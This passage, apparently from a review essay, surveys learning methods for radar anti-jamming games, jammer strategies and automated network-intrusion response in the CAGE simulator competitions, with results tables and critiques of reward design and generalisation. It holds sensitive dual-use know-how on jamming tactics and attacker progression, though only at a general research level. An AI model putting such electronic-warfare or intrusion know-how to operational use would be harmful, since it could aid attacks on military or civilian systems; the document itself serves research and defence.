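where $P_{fa}$ is the false-alarm rate. With one false alarm in 10,000, a ratio of 100 gives a 91% chance of detection, a ratio of 10 gives 43%, and a ratio of 1 gives only 1%. Engineers usually quote these ratios in decibels (dB): 10 dB means ten times, 20 dB a hundred times, and 3 dB roughly double. Other studies use other formulas. The one in Zhu, He and colleagues (2023), in *Online Decision-making Method for Frequency-agile Radar Based on Multi-Armed Bandit*, gives 61% for a ratio of 10, so detection probabilities from different studies are not directly comparable.

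Distance favours the jammer. A radar pulse spreads out on its way to the target and the echo spreads out on its way back, so doubling the distance cuts the echo's power to a sixteenth. The jamming signal travels only one way, so doubling the distance cuts its power to a quarter. This is why the 10-watt jammer that Li and colleagues set against a 30-kilowatt radar could compete at a range of 100 kilometres.

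A radar finds weak targets by adding up the echoes from several pulses, a technique called coherent processing. Echoes on the same frequency reinforce each other, while noise partly cancels. Changing frequency between pulses makes the echoes harder to combine, so weak targets are harder to detect.

*An Intelligent Frequency Decision Method for a Frequency Agile Radar* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates a radar that divides each pulse into three subpulses and chooses a frequency for each. With the jammer on frequency 1, sending the subpulses on frequencies 1, 2 and 3 gave a ratio of 12.7 dB. Sending all three on frequency 3 gave 17.6 dB, about three times as high. Repeating a good frequency can therefore improve the ratio, but it also makes the radar easier to predict.

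Noise jamming hides a target's echo, while a deceptive repeater jammer records the radar's pulse and sends back delayed copies, each of which looks like an echo from a more distant target. Each microsecond of delay makes the false target appear 150 metres farther away. *From Simulation to Semi-Physical Validation* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models a jammer that chooses how long to listen and how many copies to send, where more copies create more false targets.

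Most published games leave out false targets. Liu and colleagues, for example, give their jammer the digital memory that a repeater uses, but the jammer can interfere with the radar only by matching its frequency.

### The contest as a game

Li and colleagues' 2022 model is a small, complete example. A game lasts four pulses. For each pulse, the radar picks one of three frequencies for each of three subpulses, which gives it 27 options. The jammer has five options: spot jamming on any one of the three frequencies, barrage jamming, or a reactive mode that listens to the first subpulse and then jams that subpulse's frequency.

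On each pulse, the radar and the jammer choose at the same moment, and each sees the other's choice afterward. After the fourth pulse, the radar's score is its probability of detecting the target, and the jammer's score is the negative of that. The game can unfold in $27^4 \times 5^4$ ways, or about 332 million.

The only hidden information is the opponent's current move, which gives both players more information than they would have in practice. A real radar may not be able to detect what the jammer did on frequencies the radar wasn't using, and a jammer usually can't determine whether the radar detected anything.

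The order of moves also matters. In Xie and colleagues' game, the radar sends its pulse first, and the jammer intercepts it before choosing a response. Choosing frequencies at random gains the radar little, because the jammer already knows the frequency when it responds. The radar has to rely on decoys and on the time the jammer needs to react. How realistic this order is depends on how fast the jammer is compared with the length of a pulse.

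### Jammers that follow a script

In early work, the jammer made no decisions. *Avoiding Jammers* (Ak and Brüggenwirth, 2019) simulated a jammer that hops between five or nine channels, with fixed probabilities for each move from one channel to another. The radar first listens without transmitting, training a network over 300,000 time slots to predict the next hop. The paper compared a deep Q-network with a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier time steps. As the hopping became more random, the recurrent network made fewer mistakes than the deep Q-network.

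They then tested two ways of using the predictions. In the first, the radar avoids the jammer's most likely next channel and picks among the others at random. In the second, it goes to the channel the jammer is least likely to visit. Both beat a radar that hopped purely at random, and the second did best. When the jammer's randomness, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, was below about 0.77, a radar using the first strategy with five channels did better than a random hopper with nine.

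This jammer never monitored the radar's transmissions, which is a serious limitation for the second strategy. Under that strategy, the radar's next channel depends only on the channel where it currently detects the jammer. A jammer that learned the pattern could use its own current channel to predict the radar's next one and hit the radar nearly every time.

Zhang and colleagues let the jammer react, but only by a fixed rule. In one set of tests, the jammer jams the frequency of the first subpulse for the rest of the pulse. In the other, it jams frequencies it intercepted in an earlier pulse.

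The radar's best response to the first rule is to use the first subpulse as bait. It sends that subpulse on one frequency and the other two on another. The jammer jams the first frequency, and the radar combines the echoes of the other two subpulses. The best such combination of frequencies detected the target in 99.7% of 1,000 trials, while sending all three subpulses on the same frequency never detected it.

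The deep Q-network succeeded on 100% of pulses against both rules. PPO succeeded on 94.0% against the first rule and 93.6% against the second, and random choice on 9.7% and 0.7%. Success appears to mean choosing one of the best combinations, since the radar still detected the target more than 75% of the time with several worse ones. But PPO succeeded in only 9% of coherent processing intervals (the groups of pulses whose echoes the radar adds up) against the first rule and 31% against the second, presumably because one poor choice spoils the whole interval.

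A jammer that ignored the first subpulse would defeat the bait immediately, but this one could not change its rule.

Scripted jammers remain common in newer work. One jammer in *A Unified Anti-Jamming Design in Complex Environments Based on Cross-Modal Fusion* (2025) rotates through three types of jamming, one per coherent processing interval. *How to Combat Reactive and Dynamic Jamming Attacks with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which is about radio links, argues that policies trained against jammers that do not respond to the transmitter fail once a sophisticated jammer adapts.

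### Jammers that choose and learn

Li and colleagues trained both sides of their four-pulse game with a neural version of counterfactual regret minimisation (deep CFR). They compared it with a deep Q-network and neural fictitious self-play, using the same algorithm for both players each time. Exploitability fell fastest with deep CFR, and the deep Q-network did not always converge.

They also tested how well each method learns against a fixed opponent. In two cases they fixed the radar's behaviour and trained the jammer, and in the other two they did the reverse. Each method had 500,000 training games. The scores are the radar's detection probability, so lower is better when the jammer is learning and higher is better when the radar is learning.

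| Fixed opponent | Learner | Deep CFR | Deep Q-network | Neural fictitious self-play |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Radar that uses one frequency throughout each pulse | Jammer | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Radar that never repeats a frequency within a pulse | Jammer | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Jammer that covers only two of the frequencies | Radar | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Jammer that only uses its reactive mode | Radar | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

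The deep Q-network came first in two of the four cases, including the one with the widest gap. Its two losses are more surprising than its two wins, because a single-player method looks for a best response, which is what is needed against a fixed opponent. The researchers give one figure per method and case and don't show how much results vary between training runs, so some of the differences may be luck.

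The trained jammers behaved sensibly. In one sampled position against a radar that stayed on one frequency, the deep CFR jammer chose the reactive mode with probability 0.51. In a position against the radar that kept changing frequency, it chose barrage jamming with probability 0.63.

The jammer was weak, though. Even the best trained jammer left the radar with a 68% chance of detection. It could only send noise and could not create false targets or divide its power unevenly between frequencies.

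Other groups have used neural fictitious self-play as their main method. Li, Jiu and colleagues first applied it to radar in *Neural Fictitious Self-Play for Radar Antijamming Dynamic Game With Imperfect Information* (2022). *Enhanced Radar Anti-Jamming With Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a version that organises actions into a hierarchy. The 2024 letter reports more accurate decisions and faster convergence than other recent methods. Fast convergence is useful for training, but the resulting policy can still be easy to exploit.

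Similar games now model several radars that work together and must decide how to divide their power. *Deep Game of Escorting Suppressive Jamming and Networked Radar Power Allocation* (2023) assigns one learning agent to a radar network and another to a jammer escorting an attacking aircraft. *Research on Power Allocation Method for Networked Radar* applies deep CFR to a version in which the players see only part of the state.

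Xie and colleagues built the jammer with the most freedom. It learns, chooses between noise and repeater jamming, and sets the details of either. For noise, these are the centre frequency and bandwidth. The radar can respond with an ordinary pulse that sweeps across a band of frequencies, or with a cover pulse, a decoy sent just before the real one.

Both sides train by self-play with AlphaZero, a DeepMind method that combines a neural network with a search through possible future moves. DeepMind designed it for games such as Go, where each player sees the other's last move. The radar contest is similar enough for the method to apply because the jammer intercepts the radar's pulse before responding. This jammer still cannot use both types of jamming at once.

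### Learning the jammer's habits during the encounter

All of these policies need long training beforehand. Liu and colleagues start with an untrained radar and let it learn while it operates. It sends four subpulses on three frequencies, which gives 81 possible pulses. The radar keeps a probability for each of them and updates it after every transmission:

$$x_{n+1}(a) \propto x_n(a)\, e^{-\eta\,\ell_n(a)}$$

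Here $x_n(a)$ is the probability of sending pulse $a$ in round $n$, and $\eta$ controls how quickly the probabilities change. The loss $\ell_n(a)$ lies between 0 and 1 and falls as the signal-to-interference-plus-noise ratio rises, until detection is very likely. This is a form of *online convex optimisation*, a family of methods for making repeated decisions when the loss from each is known only afterwards.

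The radar observes the loss for only the pulse it sent, so it has to estimate the rest. Exp3, a standard algorithm, divides the observed loss by the probability of sending that pulse and assigns zero to the other 80. These estimates are correct on average but very noisy.

Liu and colleagues propose two improved algorithms. The first works out from the received signal which frequencies the jammer used, then calculates how well each of the 81 pulses would have performed. The second also counts how the jammer responded to each recent sequence of pulses and keeps a separate set of probabilities for each sequence, so it can learn that a particular pair of pulses usually provokes a particular response.

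They tested the algorithms against three simulated jammers. The first draws from a fixed mix of patterns. The second copies frequencies from set positions in the radar's last two pulses. The third finds the two most common frequencies in those pulses and jams the more common one with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. The table shows roughly how many pulses each algorithm needed before it consistently achieved a ratio of 3 dB.

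| Jammer | Exp3 | Deep Q-network | Inferring the jammer's frequencies | Learning the jammer's rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed mix of patterns | 9,000 | 40,000 | 1,500 | 8 |
| Copies set positions | Not achieved | 200,000 | Not achieved | 1,200 |
| Jams the commonest frequencies | Not achieved | 1.2 million | Not achieved | 2,200 |

The simulated radar sends 1,000 pulses a second, so the best algorithm needs about two seconds against the last jammer, while the deep Q-network needs about 20 minutes. The encounter may well be over by then.

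The comparison somewhat favours the winner, which was designed with knowledge of how many past pulses the jammer looks at. A radar would not normally know this. Exp3 also cannot use the jammer's frequencies.

The proof that accompanies the algorithm does not guarantee this speed either. It shows only that the average extra cost per pulse, compared with the best possible choices, is at most about

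$$2\sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal{H}| \ln 81}{N}}$$

after $N$ pulses, where $|\mathcal{H}|$ is the number of possible recent histories. Even if the history includes only the radar's own last two pulses, there are $81^2 = 6{,}561$ of them. The limit then stays above 1, the highest cost there is, for the first 115,000 pulses. The result of 2,200 pulses is a finding from simulation, and it probably depends on the radar settling on a few favourite pulses so that the same histories keep recurring.

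None of these jammers could change its rule, so in that respect they had less freedom than the 2022 jammer. The algorithm also gives old and new observations equal weight, so a jammer could behave predictably for a few thousand pulses and then switch, leaving the radar with a detailed but wrong model of it.

### Does the radar need a deep network?

Zhu and colleagues argue against using reinforcement learning here, saying that it needs a great deal of training before use and comes with no guarantee when the jammer keeps changing. They treat the problem as a *multi-armed bandit*, in which a player repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs and sees only the payoff of the option it chose. Their method modifies a bandit algorithm called Exp3 so that it settles faster when the jamming stays constant. With no jamming, the radar sent about 95% of its pulses on the best channel.

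The simulated radar has 30 channels and sends 100,000 pulses in two seconds. A barrage jammer operates throughout, and a second jammer joins it after a tenth of a second. In one scenario, the second jammer sweeps across the band on a fixed schedule. In the other, it centres its noise on the frequency the radar used last. The table shows how many of the 100,000 pulses detected the target.

| Radar's method | Sweeping jammer | Jammer that follows the radar |
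| --- | --- | --- |
| Random hopping | 53,965 | 54,048 |
| UCB1, a bandit method that always makes a definite choice | 55,951 | 16,265 |
| Exp3 | 72,825 | 55,135 |
| Zhu and colleagues' variant | 72,837 | 55,170 |

The new method made 35% more detections than random hopping against the sweeping jammer, but only 2% more against the follower. UCB1 did far worse than random hopping against the follower, because it keeps returning to channels that have worked well and the follower is already jamming them.

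The gain is so small because a bandit algorithm chooses every pulse's channel from a single set of probabilities, regardless of the last pulse. The follower jammer covers about five channels around the radar's previous one, so a radar could escape it every time by alternating between two distant channels. Avoiding the channels near the last one requires remembering it, which Liu and colleagues' table of histories allows, as does a deep Q-network that takes the last pulse as an input.

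Against a jammer with a short memory, the radar therefore needs a memory of its own, and a table is enough to provide it. The table becomes impractical as the jammer's memory grows. With 81 possible pulses, a history of two pulses gives 6,561 cases, but a history of four gives 43 million, most of which will never occur often enough to learn from. A neural network can apply what it learned from one history to similar ones, which seems the best argument for using one here.

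Liu and colleagues' deep Q-network started with no training, whereas an armed force could pre-train one for months in a simulator against a large pool of jammers. Zhu and colleagues would reply that nobody knows the enemy's jamming strategy in advance. A useful test would compare a pre-trained network with an algorithm that learns during the engagement, against a jammer that neither had encountered.

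A jammer with unlimited memory can defeat both approaches. It can run a copy of the radar's learning algorithm and jam each channel with exactly the probability that the radar will use it. According to a theoretical result cited by Zhu and colleagues, the radar then falls behind by a steady amount per pulse, and no bandit algorithm can prevent this.

Randomising still limits the damage, as long as the jammer has to commit before it sees the pulse. In the two-frequency example from the first section, a radar using the first of Liu and colleagues' algorithms would average at least about 0.375 per pulse in the long run, even against a jammer that learns.

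### The jammer's side

A jammer learning during an encounter cannot observe the radar's detection probability, so it lacks the score that simulated games provide. In *Jamming Strategy Optimization through Dual Q-Learning Model against Adaptive Radar* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), the jammer judges its success from changes in the radar's behaviour.

The simulated radar has four modes: search, acquisition, tracking and guidance, which is the most dangerous for the target. When the radar detects the target clearly, it moves to a more threatening mode. If jamming reaches a certain level, the radar takes countermeasures, and if jamming gets stronger still, it drops back to a less threatening mode. The jammer measures seven properties of the radar's signal, including its power, its bandwidth and the time between pulses. It earns a reward when the signal changes in a way that suggests the jamming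 is disrupting the radar.

The jammer uses Q-learning with tables instead of neural networks. It splits the decision between two learners, which keeps each table small. One learner chooses between spot and barrage jamming, and the other sets the frequency and timing of each pulse.

On average across 500 simulations of 200 jamming rounds each, the split version raised the ratio of jamming to echo by only 4.05% over standard Q-learning, but it settled 34.94% sooner. It also cut the number of rounds the radar spent in guidance mode by 64.94%, which matters more to the aircraft under threat. Like Li and colleagues' jammer, it learned to use spot jamming when the radar's frequency changed in a regular pattern and barrage jamming when it didn't.

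The radar in this study did not learn and followed fixed rules for changing mode. The researchers warn that their method performs worse when the jammer misjudges the radar's mode or pulse settings, which they say happens often in practice.

### Programmes and equipment

DARPA's Adaptive Radar Countermeasures programme addressed the same side of the contest. It aimed to let an aircraft work out a countermeasure to an unfamiliar radar during the flight, without waiting for engineers to write one. This goal is not evidence that any aircraft can do it. The US Air Force's faster reprogramming, described in the first section, still relies on people on the ground.

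Most measured results in this field come from simulation, but Xie and colleagues connected their trained radar and jammer to hardware that generates, transmits and processes real signals. Such a test includes processing delays and synchronisation errors that simulators often leave out. Xie and colleagues report that adding search made the radar's training converge faster, and that the two policies could play against each other on the equipment.

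This test is better evidence than a simulation that the method can run on real hardware. But it took place in a laboratory, against a jammer the researchers designed themselves, so it cannot show how the radar would cope with an enemy's jammer. An armed force with good results from the field would have good reason to keep them secret, so published research is a poor guide to what equipment in service can do.

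## Network defender against intruder

Most AI in network security is used to detect intrusions, but detecting an intrusion does not stop it. *Detection* means deciding whether an alert or a file is a sign of an attack, and *response* means acting against the attack, such as by killing a process, reinstalling a machine or cutting it off from the network. CSET gives the example of malware that Russia launched against Ukraine on the eve of the 2022 invasion. Within hours, engineers had analysed it and supplied signatures to identify it, but the attackers were already inside the networks. The malware was still disabling computers at least a month later.

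Responding to an intrusion suits reinforcement learning because each action changes what the intruder can do next, and does some harm even if the alarm was false. Many organisations automate the simplest cases with playbooks, which are rules that isolate or reinstall a machine as soon as a known signature appears. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) write in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* that they know of no working network that uses a response policy learned by reinforcement learning. The evidence for such policies comes almost entirely from simulators and small test networks.

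Unlike the radar groups, many network researchers use the same simulator, the Cyber Operations Research Gym (CybORG), and enter the CAGE Challenges, a series of public competitions that run on it.

### The network in CAGE Challenge 2

*On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes the second challenge. It is set in a factory network with 13 machines in three subnets, which are sections separated by firewalls. One subnet holds users' computers, the next holds company servers, and the last holds the operational server that keeps the factory running. The attacker, called the Red agent, starts with full control (root access) of one user's computer.

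Red advances in five steps. It finds the machines on a subnet, scans one of them for running services, exploits a flaw in a service to get in, and raises its access to root. Once it has root access on the operational server, it can take the fifth step, Impact, which disrupts the factory.

The defender, called the Blue agent, chooses one action per time step. It can analyse a machine for signs of the intruder, Red, set up one of several decoy services on it, or try to evict Red. *Remove* evicts Red only if Red does not yet have root access. *Restore* returns the machine to a clean state and works on every machine except the one where Red started. Blue has 11 actions of this kind and can use each on any of 13 machines, which gives 143 choices. It can also monitor the whole network or do nothing, for a total of 145.

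Blue faces three scripted attackers. B-line starts with the network layout and takes the shortest route to the operational server. Meander has to explore, and tries to gain root access to every machine on a subnet before moving to the next. Sleep does nothing, which tests whether Blue can avoid intervening when there is no attack.

### What the reward encourages

At every time step, Blue receives the reward

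$$R = -0.1\,(h-1) - s - r - 10\,i$$

where $h$ and $s$ are the numbers of ordinary hosts and servers on which Red has root access, $r$ is 1 if Blue used Restore, and $i$ is 1 if Red's Impact succeeded. The formula subtracts 1 from $h$ because Blue can never evict Red from its first machine. A perfect score is 0.

Suppose Red holds three hosts and one server, and Blue restores a machine. The reward is $-0.2 - 1 - 1 = -2.2$. If Red also disrupts the operational server in the same step, the reward is $-12.2$.

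Blue loses 1 point for restoring a user's computer and saves 0.1 points per step afterwards, so it needs ten steps to recover the penalty, and longer if Red breaks in again. In a 30-step game, a restore after step 20 can't recover the penalty through that saving. When Blue restores a server, it recovers the penalty after one step. Blue therefore has a reason to concentrate on the servers and leave users' computers under Red's control, especially near the end of a game. Restoring a user's computer could still be worthwhile if it blocked Red's route to the operational server, but Red always keeps its first machine and can start again from there.

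Remove costs nothing, even when there is no intruder to remove. On a real network, killing processes for no reason would interrupt people's work.

### Who won, and how

The organisers received 18 entries and could evaluate 16. They ran 1,000 games at each of three lengths (30, 50 and 100 steps) for each pairing of a defender with an attacker. The table shows approximate average scores for some entries in the longest games. The last three rows are the organisers' baselines, as reported by Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues (2022) in *Beyond CAGE*.

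| Defender | Against B-line | Against Meander |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hierarchical PPO with some hand-written rules (1st place) | −13.8 | −16.6 |
| Majority vote among groups of PPO policies (2nd) | −11.4 | −19.4 |
| A single tuned PPO policy (10th) | −17.2 | −22.9 |
| Hierarchical PPO of a different design (14th) | −17.4 | −57.7 |
| Baseline: PPO | −30.2 | −22.2 |
| Baseline: a rule that only uses Restore | −184.3 | −192.6 |
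| Baseline: do nothing | −1,134.0 | −972.4 |

Hierarchical PPO entries were the strongest overall, although no entry came first in every test. The designer usually trains one PPO policy against B-line and another against Meander, then adds a selector that identifies the attacker and switches to the matching policy.

The 14th-placed entry was also hierarchical, but one of its policies chose the type of action and another chose the target. It did poorly against Meander, which suggests that the winners did well because they recognised the attacker, and that a hierarchy alone does not help much.

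Recognising the attacker works if the designer knows every attacker in advance. If a new kind of attacker appears, the selector still has to pick one of its existing specialists, which will play a best response to a different attacker, as the PoolFlip specialists did when they met unfamiliar attackers. An intruder who knew about the selector could also begin like B-line and then change tactics.

### New attackers and rearranged networks

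Wolk and colleagues, whose entry, a vote among PPO policies, had taken second place, tested their six entries outside the competition's conditions. All six had trained on the same small set of scripted attackers, so the tests show how far such training carries over to other conditions. None used a selector to identify the attacker, so the results are only indirect evidence about that design.

They first changed one rule in Meander, which never returns to a machine it has successfully exploited, even if Blue has since evicted it. The new version, RandomMeander, picks any machine it has discovered. It wastes many turns on machines it already holds, and the restore-only rule scored better against it than against Meander (−175.2 compared with −192.6).

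Most of the learned defenders did worse against this less efficient attacker. The second-placed entry's score fell from −19.5 to −26.8, and the single tuned PPO policy's fell from −22.8 to −37.5. Both still scored far above the restore-only rule, and most entries lost only about seven points or less. But a small change to a clumsy script caused these drops, and Wolk and colleagues suggest that a more effective untested attacker may exist. They did not train an attacker specifically to beat one of their defenders, which would be a harsher test.

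They then changed the network. The scores below add up the averages against B-line and Meander at all three game lengths.

| Defender | Original network | Four user machines swapped | Two servers swapped | Extra routes between subnets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vote among groups of PPO policies | −57.1 | −166.2 | −172.3 | −71.2 |
| Single tuned PPO policy | −73.4 | −95.2 | −165.6 | −74.3 |

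Swapping two servers tripled the second-placed entry's losses, even though the network kept the same structure and the same machines. This happened because each bit of Blue's observation describes one particular machine. The policy had learned facts about the machine in each position, such as which decoy works on it, and the swap made those facts wrong. Adding extra routes did much less damage, though the researchers consider it the most realistic of the three changes, since a defender usually knows what its machines are but may not know every path between them.

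### What two top defenders actually did

A score does not show how a policy earned it, so Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues replayed the first- and third-placed defenders and recorded the true state of every machine before and after each action (*Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*, 2025). They could not reproduce the official scores exactly, but they found the same general pattern.

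About 56% of the winner's actions were Removes, but only 0.26% of its actions were Removes aimed at a machine where Remove could have worked. This is to be expected when the reward doesn't penalise Remove, because the policy has to choose an action at every step and a pointless Remove brings no greater penalty than waiting.

Both defenders also overused Restore. About 65–70% of their Restores were on machines where Red had only user-level access, so Remove, which carries no penalty, would have worked just as well. Some of this caution is reasonable, because 20–25% of Red's successful exploits gave it root access immediately, and Remove fails in that case.

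The defenders were still effective. They usually evicted Red within one or two steps, and their decoys blocked up to 94% of the exploits that would have given Red root access directly. The third-placed defender always had decoys on the company servers by the time Red attacked them, but it had none in place for most attacks on users' computers. That fits the reward, which values a server ten times as highly as a user's computer, although attacks on users' computers also tend to come early, before Blue can set up many decoys.

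The defenders' behaviour against the Sleep attacker bears on the selector. Both defenders did nothing at almost every step against it, and never chose to do nothing against the other two attackers. They had evidently learned to tell when nobody was attacking. If an intruder stayed quiet for the opening steps and then attacked, the defenders might therefore still do nothing, unless their policy keeps checking for an attack. Neither Claypoole and colleagues nor Wolk and colleagues tested this.

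### Teams of defenders in CAGE Challenge 4

A single Blue agent becomes impractical as the network grows. In CAGE Challenge 2, each machine adds 11 actions, so an agent defending 1,000 machines would have about 11,000 choices at each step. *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues) presents CAGE Challenge 4 as a test of the alternative, a team of defenders that each protect part of the network. Defence laboratories in Australia, Canada, the UK and the US took part in the work.

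The team has five Blue agents. Each sees only its own part of the network and can broadcast eight bits to the others at each step. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (Castro, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes simulated users who also work on the network and occasionally fall for a phishing message that lets Red in. The team loses points when these users can't work, whether Red broke the service or Blue took it offline. A game lasts 500 steps, and the rules about which parts of the network may communicate change during play.

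The simulator also generates a new layout for every game, with one to six servers and three to ten user machines in each zone. This prevents a policy from memorising the layout, the weakness Wolk and colleagues had found.

The hand-written defenders won. *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (2026) attributes this to practical knowledge that the learned teams did not acquire reliably: which actions are valid, which alerts to ignore, which traffic to allow in each phase, and when Remove or Restore is worth using. The best learned entry, KEEP, came fifth, according to *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025). KEEP treats the network as a graph and applies the same learned calculation to every machine and connection, so it can handle a network of any size.

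Some of the difficulty may have come from the simulator. In CAGE Challenge 4, Restore takes five steps and Remove takes three. Rice and colleagues found that if a Blue agent receives a new order before it has finished the last one, the simulator silently discards the new order, but still deducts a point if it was a Restore. The observation described in the challenge's documentation does not show whether an agent is busy. KEEP gets this information another way, and when the researchers switched off its check for busy agents, its usual loss of about 190 points per game grew by 99.6.

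The challenge's published reward tables omit the one-point penalty for Restore. This penalty accounts for 41% of KEEP's losses and for 40 of the 51 points by which KEEP trails H-MARL Expert, a hierarchical defender. Most of that gap therefore reflects how often each defender orders a Restore and is weak evidence of how well each keeps Red out.

Chance also affects the scores. Two identical copies of KEEP can differ by up to 14.9 points over the same 100 games, because the policy draws its actions at random. The top two entries on the leaderboard were only 4.65 points apart. McFadden and colleagues' review of security research lists eleven recurring pitfalls of this kind.

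Rice and colleagues also wrote a new attacker with the same actions as the standard one but designed to do more damage. It gains root access faster, returns to machines it already holds and spends more of its time disrupting services. Against it, KEEP's average score fell from −187 to −1,116, and H-MARL Expert's from −136 to −843.

A more destructive attacker would hurt any defender, so not all of the extra loss comes from a failure to generalise, but much of it was avoidable. The researchers added a simple rule that ordered extra Restores, and gave it perfect information about which machines Red held. It recovered 59% of the extra loss for KEEP and 67% for H-MARL Expert. No real defender would have that information, so these figures show how much there was to gain, not what a better policy would achieve.

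Castro and colleagues earlier found that a team based on KEEP scored about the same against several different attackers, including one that focused on disruption. But they ran only two games per test, and their attackers were different scripts. Together, the two results suggest that changing the attacker's style matters less than changing how much damage it does once inside.

### A simpler reward

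The reward in CAGE Challenge 2 combines several penalties, and its designers had to choose their relative sizes. They made one disruption of the factory as bad as Red holding a server for ten steps. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, tested whether Blue would learn better from a simpler reward. One of their rewards gives Blue a point for every step in which Red has compromised nothing and is still in the user subnet, and zero otherwise. They call this a sparse reward, although a good defender earns it often, because each game begins with a nearly clean network.

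To compare policies trained on different rewards, they needed a measure that did not depend on any of those rewards. They counted the compromised machines in the middle and at the end of each step and took the larger number, because the usual observation at the end misses any machine that Red captures and Blue restores within the same step.

Researchers trained 25 PPO policies for each reward function against the B-line attacker in a faster version of CAGE Challenge 2, then tested each policy in 1,000 games of 100 steps.

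| Measure (lower is better) | Standard CAGE reward | Sparse reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compromised machines per step, average | 1.41 | 1.29 |
| Compromised machines per step, worst 5% | 2.02 | 3.11 |
| Times Red gained root access in the company-server subnet, per game | 21.80 | 1.31 |
| Times Red gained root access in the operational subnet, per game | 8.12 | 0.33 |
| Successful disruptions of the operational server, per game | 0.03 | 0.28 |

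The policies trained on the sparse reward kept Red out of the important subnets much better. They also used Restore less often, even though only the standard reward penalizes it. Bates and colleagues conclude that the sparse reward matches the goals of network security more closely.

The scenario's purpose was to prevent Red from disrupting the factory, but the table shows that Red did so about once every four games under the sparse reward, compared with once every 33 under the standard reward. The worst results were also worse under the sparse reward. Whether it is better depends on how one weighs an occasional disruption against 28 more captures of important machines per game, the kind of judgement the simpler reward was supposed to avoid. The sparse reward also indicates where Blue should keep the attacker, so some of the improvement may come from that hint and not from the simplicity.

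The case is stronger in Yawning Titan, a more abstract simulator, where the researchers tested networks of 2 to 50 machines arranged in a line. When Red always moved first, a sparse reward that also deducted a point when Red held the whole network left an average of 0.90 machines compromised, compared with 5.65 for a complex reward. When the order of moves was random, the averages rose to 4.50 and 13.24. Real attackers don't take turns, so scores from most of these simulators are probably too optimistic.

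### From the simulator to a working network

An emulated network (a virtual copy like Hammar's) would be more realistic for training than a simulator, but it is slow. Wolk and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which one game on a small emulated network took 20 to 30 minutes. A million games at 20 minutes each would take 38 years on a single copy. Researchers can run many copies at once, but this is expensive.

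*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) reports the advice of 25 specialists who met online in November 2025. It divides the sim-to-real gap into two parts: how faithfully the simulator reproduces machines, users and attackers, and how the designer turns the defence problem into observations, actions, time steps and rewards. Even a perfect copy of a network would produce a poor defender if the designer got the second part wrong.

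The observations a simulator gives Blue often cause problems. If they include direct confirmation that a machine is compromised, Blue learns to depend on information no monitoring tool can provide. The specialists recommend building observations from the alerts and logs that real tools produce. The length of the games also causes problems. Most simulated games end after a fixed number of steps, but some intruders stay in a network for months or years before they act, and training on short games does not reward a policy for preparing for them.

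Hicks and colleagues also warn that training against attackers with fixed strategies produces brittle policies, as the tests with altered attackers showed. They suggest training against attackers that vary, switch strategy or learn alongside the defender. Opponent pools and self-play could supply such attackers, but they have the drawbacks described earlier.

The UK's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme went a step beyond Hammar's virtual copy by transferring an agent from the PrimAITE simulator to PalisAIDE, a test system that uses virtual machines and physical hardware. Hicks and colleagues cite a report that the transfer had some success but required a great deal of engineering. The test was still not in a working organisation with real users and a hostile intruder.

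### Language models as defenders

Large language models learn a good deal about computers and attacks from their training text, so one might be able to defend a network without further training. Castro and colleagues tested this in CAGE Challenge 4 by translating each observation into text and prompting a model to choose an action. A team run by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, averaged −2,547, compared with −493 for the team based on KEEP. The language models sometimes misinterpreted messages from the other agents. Before the researchers defined Remove in the prompt, one model interpreted it as disconnecting the machine.

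The comparison put the language models at a disadvantage. Their instructions did not mention the reward or the option of waiting while an action finished. The instructions also included a warning that Restore could disrupt users, which may be why the models avoided it. Much stronger models are now available.

The language-model team was also much slower, taking 104 times as long per game as the KEEP team. In CAGE Challenge 2, *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making* (2025) measured about 3.7 seconds per answer for a language model, compared with milliseconds for PPO. To avoid this delay, it used the language model only to guide a PPO defender early in training, after which the defender acted alone. A delay of a few seconds may still be acceptable when an intruder takes minutes to move between machines.

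A more recent experiment favours language models. Doppalapudi, Bastian and Shah (2026), in *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models*, simulated networks of 15, 100 and 1,010 machines in Cyberwheel. A planner chooses which subnet to protect for the next five steps, and an executor decides whether to place a decoy there, isolate a machine or do nothing. The researchers trained a new PPO planner and executor for each network, then replaced the planner, or both, with a language model that received no further training. The table shows the percentage of steps in which the attacker achieved its final goal of disrupting a server.

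| Network | PPO planner and executor | Llama-3.3-70B planner, PPO executor | Llama-3.3-70B planner and executor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 machines | 1.22 | 16.45 | 0.10 |
| 100 machines | 5.10 | 3.20 | 0.05 |
| 1,010 machines | 15.20 | 9.25 | 0.00 |

The language model did best as both planner and executor, on every network and without retraining. Using it only as the planner made results much worse on the smallest network. On the largest, three different language models produced identical results as planners, which suggests that their choices had little effect on the PPO executor's actions.

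Model size and ability mattered more than specialist training. With a 3-billion-parameter model defending the largest network, the attacker succeeded in 14.10% of steps. A 70-billion-parameter model trained for cybersecurity held the attacker to 0.05% on the smallest network but failed on the largest, where the attacker succeeded in 11.60% of steps.

These results address the weakness that Wolk and colleagues exposed, because a model that reads a description of a network doesn't need each machine to stay in the same position in a list. But the PPO defenders were weak baselines on the larger networks, and the test did not include a hand-written defender, the kind that won CAGE Challenge 4. Each result comes from 20 games with one random seed and one scripted attacker.

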